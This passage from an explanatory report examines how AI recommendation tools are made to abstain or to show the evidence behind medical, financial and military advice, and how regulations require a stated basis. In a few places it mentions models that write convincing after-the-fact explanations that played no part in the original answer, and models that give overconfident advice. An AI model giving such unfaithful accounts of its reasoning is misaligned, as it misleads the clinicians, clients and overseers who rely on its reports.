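A filter works on a finished draft, but developers can also train a model to abstain before it writes a recommendation. They can do this by penalizing wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, a right one earns one and abstaining scores zero, answering beats abstaining only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. The penalty therefore sets the threshold for answering, and developers should choose it with the people who will bear the consequences.

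Several systems look for missing evidence before they answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes KnowGuard, which scores whether a network of medical facts contains enough evidence, and MediQ, which asks a follow-up question when information is missing. Asking is often better than giving no answer, because the patient may supply the missing fact in a few seconds. According to *Unanimously Wrong*, existing medical systems either need extra resources or use a cut-off with no guarantee about errors.

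Models may also abstain for the wrong reason. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed key details from medical multiple-choice questions and gave models the option to abstain. Offering the option changed the models' uncertainty much more than removing the details did. In a good clinical model, removing an important fact should have the larger effect and make the model less certain. Developers could test this with pairs of cases that are identical except that one omits a decisive fact, such as whether the patient is pregnant, and give credit only if the model answers the complete case and abstains on the other.

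Abstaining also means withholding some correct answers. On the guideline questions from Guan and colleagues, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" 37% of the time and GPT-5 2.5%. GPT-4o gave fewer superseded or invented answers (9% against 18%), but also fewer current ones (45% against 71%). That is about three fewer right answers for every wrong one avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The two models differ in many other ways, so the figures do not show what would happen if GPT-5 abstained more.

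### Value judgements without a citation

A recommendation can pass all these checks while its most important assumption goes unchecked. In the earlier example of a suspected clot, whether to treat or wait depended on how bad a missed clot is compared with unnecessary treatment. A model could cite the same record and trials for either recommendation, and both would pass a citation test.

Citing a guideline helps in part, because the recommendation then reflects a panel's weighing of the harms and not the model's. But a patient who dreads injections may weigh those harms differently. Software could show the assumed weighting beside the advice: "This assumes that a missed clot is nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment." The doctor or patient could then change the number and see whether the advice changed.

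*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) builds such judgements into a conformal method for medical images. Before calibration, people specify the possible actions, the penalty for each one and which actions would be harmful for a severe condition. For melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the penalty is 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for referral to a dermatologist, 1 for a biopsy and 0 for urgent specialist care. Five clinicians contributed to these specifications.

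The method adds a penalty for harmful actions when a severe condition seems likely. On chest X-rays, it reduced the share of severe cases that received a harmful action from 4.68% to 0.54%. The average loss from its decisions rose from 0.391 to 1.181 because it recommended action for more people who did not need it. Always taking the safest action would have produced an average loss of 2.935. A hospital can use these figures to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

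Li and Yu also designed the software to withhold claims about its own safety that the data could not support. The software made no harmful choices among 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, but with so few cases, even a simple 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 7%. After a correction for the many policies and groups they tested, the limit was 21.6%, so the software would not certify an error rate below 5%.

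The system classified images and chose from a short list of actions, but a language model can recommend almost anything, and nobody can rate the harm of every possible sentence in advance. Developers could still use the method by having the model choose from a fixed list, such as "treat now", "scan first" and "no action", and write only the explanation in its own words.

### Which methods researchers have tried on recommendations

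The table shows how close the main tests came to real advice.

| Method | What researchers tested | Advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (Bergamaschi and colleagues) | Treatment plans and other answers for written cases | Yes |
| Printing guideline lines (Ive and colleagues) | Questions about clinical guidelines | Yes, from guideline panels |
| Limits on drug changes (Huh and colleagues) | Agreement with doctors' prescriptions | Yes |
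| Claim checking (Liang and colleagues) | Judgements about bias in trials | No |
| Conformal filtering (Mohri and Hashimoto; Chen and colleagues) | Biographies, general knowledge and mathematics | No |
| Penalties for harmful actions (Li and Yu) | Actions based on medical images | Yes, without a language model |

The best-tested way to improve a model's advice is to give it the relevant guideline. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested this with GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases. The recommendations came closer to the guidelines, but scattered errors remained.

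Bergamaschi and colleagues also measured what doctors did with a model's recommendations. Nine primary care physicians wrote answers for 200 scenarios. After they reviewed the recommendations, the share of answers that followed BMJ Best Practice rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, mainly because the physicians left out less. The improvement is large, but Google's researchers were testing Google's models, and they graded the answers with another Gemini model, calibrated against physicians' ratings. BMJ Best Practice also relies on expert opinion where evidence is scarce, so an answer can follow it perfectly without strong evidence.

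A system designed to cite guidelines may never have had its advice tested. *HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes software that estimates the risk of liver disease and writes a report that cites guidelines. The published evaluation covers only the risk estimates, because the records needed to evaluate the reports no longer existed.

In finance, the question sets RIRAG and FinRegQA-EU test whether a model can find and explain rules. Singha Roy and colleagues found that full documents and better instructions made overstated conclusions in research reports much less common. Both kinds of test are useful, but neither measures whether software withholds a bad investment recommendation or an unnecessary report to the authorities.

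The Brazilian Air Force test also measured knowledge. Four image analysts and the retrieval system answered ten multiple-choice questions based on a manual for identifying electronic equipment. The system scored 8, matching the analysts, and finished in 7.1 minutes, while the analysts averaged 26.5. Dantas and colleagues did not ask it to propose a target or a course of action. A test closer to targeting would plant known faults, such as a building record that relies on seven-year-old photographs, and count how often the software withheld the target.

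## Rules that require a stated basis

Some laws and professional standards already require a person or software to show grounds for a recommendation. Most predate today's language models. They differ in who can see the grounds and in whether the grounds concern one recommendation or the tool that produced it.

| Rule | What someone must show | To whom | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US test for medical decision-support software | The basis for the software's recommendations | The health professional using it | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
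| US certification of health-record software | Who built and paid for a predictive tool, its data and its performance | The software's users | The federal health department |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system's purpose, accuracy and limits | The organisation using it | National authorities |
| US intelligence standard ICD 203 | Sources, uncertainty, and which statements are judgements | Readers of intelligence reports | The intelligence agencies |
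| US best-interest rule for brokers | A reasonable basis for believing that the advice serves the client | Regulators who examine the firm | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator |
| UK suitability rules | How the advice fits the client's needs | The client, in writing | The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) |

### The FDA's test for decision-support software

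In 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device rules, if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains these conditions. The software must not analyse scans or signals such as heart tracings, must work from medical information such as a patient's record or a guideline, and must advise health professionals, not patients. Its maker must also intend it to let those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

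To meet the last condition, the FDA suggests that developers identify the patients the software is for, the information it needs, and how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also point out relevant facts that are missing or unexpected. In one of the agency's examples, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength (including its size and whether it was randomised), and the studies that best match the patient. A program that did all this would come close to satisfying an evidence rule.

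The 2026 revision is more lenient about single recommendations. The FDA still expects software to offer options rather than issue a directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this among the main changes since the 2022 version.

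For the woman awaiting a hip replacement, the output "Use enoxaparin" would probably not qualify for this leniency, because aspirin is also acceptable for patients at routine risk. "Enoxaparin and aspirin are both options" would be more likely to qualify. However, the developer has to work out when only one option is appropriate, and software that fails to account for aspirin will wrongly treat enoxaparin as the only one.

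In another example, a program summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to review and revise. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against this program, but it would if the program drew on information that nobody could verify as coming from accepted sources. A model that retrieves a current guideline is much more likely to meet this standard than one that answers from its training alone.

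Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may therefore be exempt from the device rules, but one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is not. National Law Review warns developers that many healthcare settings could count as time-critical.

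The test determines which software the FDA regulates as a device. It does not forbid unsupported recommendations, and the guidance is not binding. The developer is the first to judge whether its own product passes. Software can pass because a doctor could review the basis for its recommendations, even if the doctor never does so or would miss a problem, as some physicians in the skin-disease study did.

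Software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, but that definition depends on the maker's intended use. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that it never intended the product for diagnosis or treatment, even if patients consult it every day.

### Labels for tools in health records

American hospitals need certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had it, according to the Federal Register (2025). Since January 2025, a rule from the federal health department's technology office (ONC) has required certified software to disclose details of any predictive tool it supplies.

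The ONC's health IT certification rule covers recommendations as well as predictions. Its definition of a predictive tool includes technology whose output "results in prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis", as quoted in DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023). Language models probably count if the developer of certified software supplies them and clinicians use them to make decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*.

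Developers must disclose 31 items about a tool, a list the industry calls a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the main ones, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. Users must be able to read the information in plain language, on the screen or through a link (HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024)).

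On 26 October 2026 ONC released a final rule, HTI-5, that ends this duty. It removes the model cards and the requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors. The original proposal would have cut 34 of the 60 certification criteria, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, but the final rule cuts 14 and revises seven.

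Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for proposing to remove the cards: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety, not clinicians.

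The opponents have the stronger argument here, because a purchasing committee can use a card once and protect thousands of patients whose doctors never open it. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's device rules, so the FDA doesn't fill the gap. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small clinic has less power to insist on it than a large hospital group.

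Model cards do not record the basis for individual recommendations. A children's hospital could learn from a card that the developer tested a model only on adults, but the card would not explain why the model advised a particular patient to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets.

Records of human review can show how often reviewers reject an AI tool's recommendations, which a label cannot. *Nonalgorithmic* describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the share to 84%, so reviewers overturned about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). The public knows this only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained them through a lawsuit. The figures do not show whether the reviewers were right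 each time, but a hospital that kept similar records would know which of its tools' recommendations its doctors reject most often.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency, AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, and many AI products that already need outside review as medical devices. Providers must give instructions to the organisations that use a system, covering its purpose, accuracy and known limits. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some uses, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in it.

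That right to an explanation comes closest to requiring a stated basis, but it applies after the decision and usually covers the main factors behind it, not the quality of the evidence. The Act also excludes military systems and does not list ordinary investment advice as a high-risk use.

Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A hospital buying software in December 2026 therefore cannot assume the duties already protect its patients.

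### Intelligence standards and military policy

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish information from their assumptions and judgements. It also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely" (55–80%), which addresses the problem Sherman Kent had with "probable".

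A report on the Chinese ship that followed this standard would have separated what the manifest listed from the conclusion that the items were nuclear components. It would also have described how the analyst reached that conclusion, so officers would have known about the chatbot before aircraft took off. However, the directive relies on analysts and their managers to apply it, and a model can easily produce phrases from it such as "We assess with moderate confidence," which are worthless if nobody made an assessment.

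The directive covers analysis but not the orders that follow, which fall under the military's own targeting doctrine. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains that this doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of civilian harm weighed against military necessity, and legal review before a commander approves a strike. These steps require grounds for an attack whether or not software proposed it, but they work only if staff have time to carry them out.

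The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's best-known policy on autonomy, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use autonomous weapons. A program that only recommends a target to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, so the directive does not require the program to show its evidence.

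Policy in 2026 has focused on speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements, except those set by statute. A presidential memorandum of 5 June calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but assigns no office to ensure this and provides no money for it.

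The Pentagon offices that might do it have lost staff. The department cut its independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and its AI governance unit has lost people through a resignation programme. Congress authorised three bodies to test and oversee military AI, but by August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines and set up none of them.

Kane and Chaudhry also cite a 2024 evaluation in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. The software has probably changed a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about Maven today. But the public has no newer figure, and the Pentagon has no independent system for producing one. An officer who receives a Maven recommendation may see the image behind it without knowing how often Maven misreads such images.

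### Brokers, advisers and banks

American brokers must have grounds for their advice, whether a person or software drafted it. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary client must have a reasonable basis for believing that it could suit at least some clients, and that it is in this client's best interest given their finances, goals and tolerance for risk. If a broker's chatbot summarised a client's statement and added "move 20% into bonds", regulators could well treat the addition as a recommendation. The firm would then need most of the information about the client that was missing from the statement.

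Under the rule, the broker must have a basis for each recommendation but generally does not have to write it down every time, so a firm could give bad advice for years before an examiner asked for its reasons. By contrast, a British adviser who recommends an investment to an ordinary client must usually provide a written report explaining how the advice meets the client's objectives and circumstances. The client can then spot a mistake, such as a retirement date that is wrong by ten years. But a language model can write a convincing suitability report for almost any portfolio, and few clients could tell whether the reasons came before the recommendation.

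FINRA has stated that its existing rules apply to generative AI. Its 2026 oversight report identifies summarising documents and extracting information as the most common use among its member firms, and warns of invented or inaccurate output. The report adds no new rules. To help firms meet their existing duties, it suggests that they keep logs of prompts and answers, record which version of a model they used and have people review the results. The logs would let an examiner see when a summary began to include advice.

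Banks have less guidance on language models. Since 2011 American regulators had expected banks to test the models they use and have independent staff challenge the results. On 17 April 2026 three regulators replaced that guidance (OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026)), and the new version does not cover language models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the regulators' explanation that generative AI and AI agents are "novel and rapidly evolving".

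Regulators cannot enforce the guidance, even for the models it covers. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and one regulator said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, banks' general duties to manage risk still apply when they use language models, and the regulators plan to ask for comments on generative AI. For now, a bank must manage the risk that a model will recommend reporting an innocent customer, but no specific standard sets out what evidence the model should give for its recommendation.

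### The rules AI companies set

AI companies also restrict advice through their terms of use. Since October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies have barred customers from using its models to give personalised advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires businesses that use its models to advise consumers on health, law or finance to have a qualified professional review the output first and to disclose that they used AI.

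Both policies require that a professional be involved, but they don't require evidence for the model's advice. A doctor who approves the advice without checking it may satisfy the wording but do little to protect the patient. The companies enforce the policies themselves, mainly by suspending accounts, and they can rarely see what happens to an answer after a customer copies it into a report.

AI developers' guidelines for how models should behave come closer to requiring a basis. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 calls for them to express no more and no less confidence than the evidence justifies. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec called for models to express uncertainty when it could matter to the user's decision. If models followed such guidelines consistently, there would be little certainty inflation. But the guidelines are training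 goals that models may not meet, and a patient who receives an overconfident answer generally cannot enforce them.

Government customers can also refuse a company's limits. Kane and Chaudhry report that the June 2026 memorandum orders the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. They see problems in letting private companies decide such matters, but argue that the Pentagon is choosing suppliers with fewer restrictions just when it is least able to check their products.

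### Three gaps in the rules

Rules for approved systems do not cover employees who use an ordinary chatbot. A hospital could require a full model card for its record software, and a doctor could still paste a patient's notes into a public website. Deloitte's client had agreed to the use of AI to analyse code, but Deloitte staff also used it for the report's citations. An employer can partly close this gap by requiring anyone who submits a recommendation, whatever tools they used, to record whether a model contributed and which sources they checked. People may not admit using a model, especially if their employer bans chatbots, so a safe and convenient approved tool would probably achieve more than a ban.

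When a model is asked why it recommended enoxaparin, it can write a sensible explanation that played no part in the original answer. A rule that requires only "an explanation" would accept this. A better rule would require the software to save the passages it retrieved before writing the advice, along with their dates, and require a person or another program to compare them with the recommendation. This would prevent anyone from finding a source afterwards and presenting it as the original reason, though it would not prove that the model relied on the saved passages.

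The third gap is that the duty often falls on the user, who may be the person least able to meet it. The analyst is responsible for the intelligence report, the broker for the advice and the doctor for the prescription, so each has a reason to check. But they cannot inspect a model's training or test it on thousands of cases, as its maker can. The user is better placed to know whether the patient has already had a blood test or the client is about to buy a house. It would make sense to divide the duty, with the maker showing how reliable the tool is and the user showing why its advice fits the case.

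### Whether the rules slow useful tools

The main objection to all these rules is that they delay tools that would help people. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the HTI-5 rule, argues that lighter requirements will bring more competitors into the market, give hospitals more choice and free developers to work on what hospitals need. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the department estimates savings of about $108 million a year. That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards alone cost.

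Some delays are excessive. Kane and Chaudhry write that certifying software as secure enough for a Pentagon network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time its developer may have replaced the model several times. If a tool prevents ten serious mistakes a month and causes two, delaying it for a year results in 96 more mistakes overall. Supporters of strict rules tend to count the harm from bad tools and overlook the harm from delaying good ones.

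Supporters of disclosure rules reply that without testing, nobody knows whether a tool prevents more mistakes than it causes. Removing a disclosure rule also shifts some of the work to the tool's users. Suppose a developer needs 400 hours to document a tool, and 500 hospitals would each need 20 hours to find the same information themselves. Dropping the rule saves the developer 400 hours but adds 10,000 hours of work across the hospitals, unless they skip the check.

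Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing speeds adoption because commanders use only what they trust. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Their argument is plausible for cautious commanders, but the false report on the Chinese ship and Central Command's reported over-reliance on Maven are evidence against it. People will often adopt an untested tool if it saves them time, and this is a stronger reason for testing than faster adoption is.

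Their more useful proposal separates security approval from performance testing. The Pentagon would give new models provisional security approval and monitor them continuously, while keeping an independent test of whether each model does what its supplier claims. The same approach could work in medicine and finance. Software that retrieves a guideline can already display its title, date and evidence rating with almost no extra work, so a rule requiring this would cause little delay. Testing whether the advice helps patients or clients takes much longer, so regulators could require it only for tools whose mistakes are hardest to reverse.
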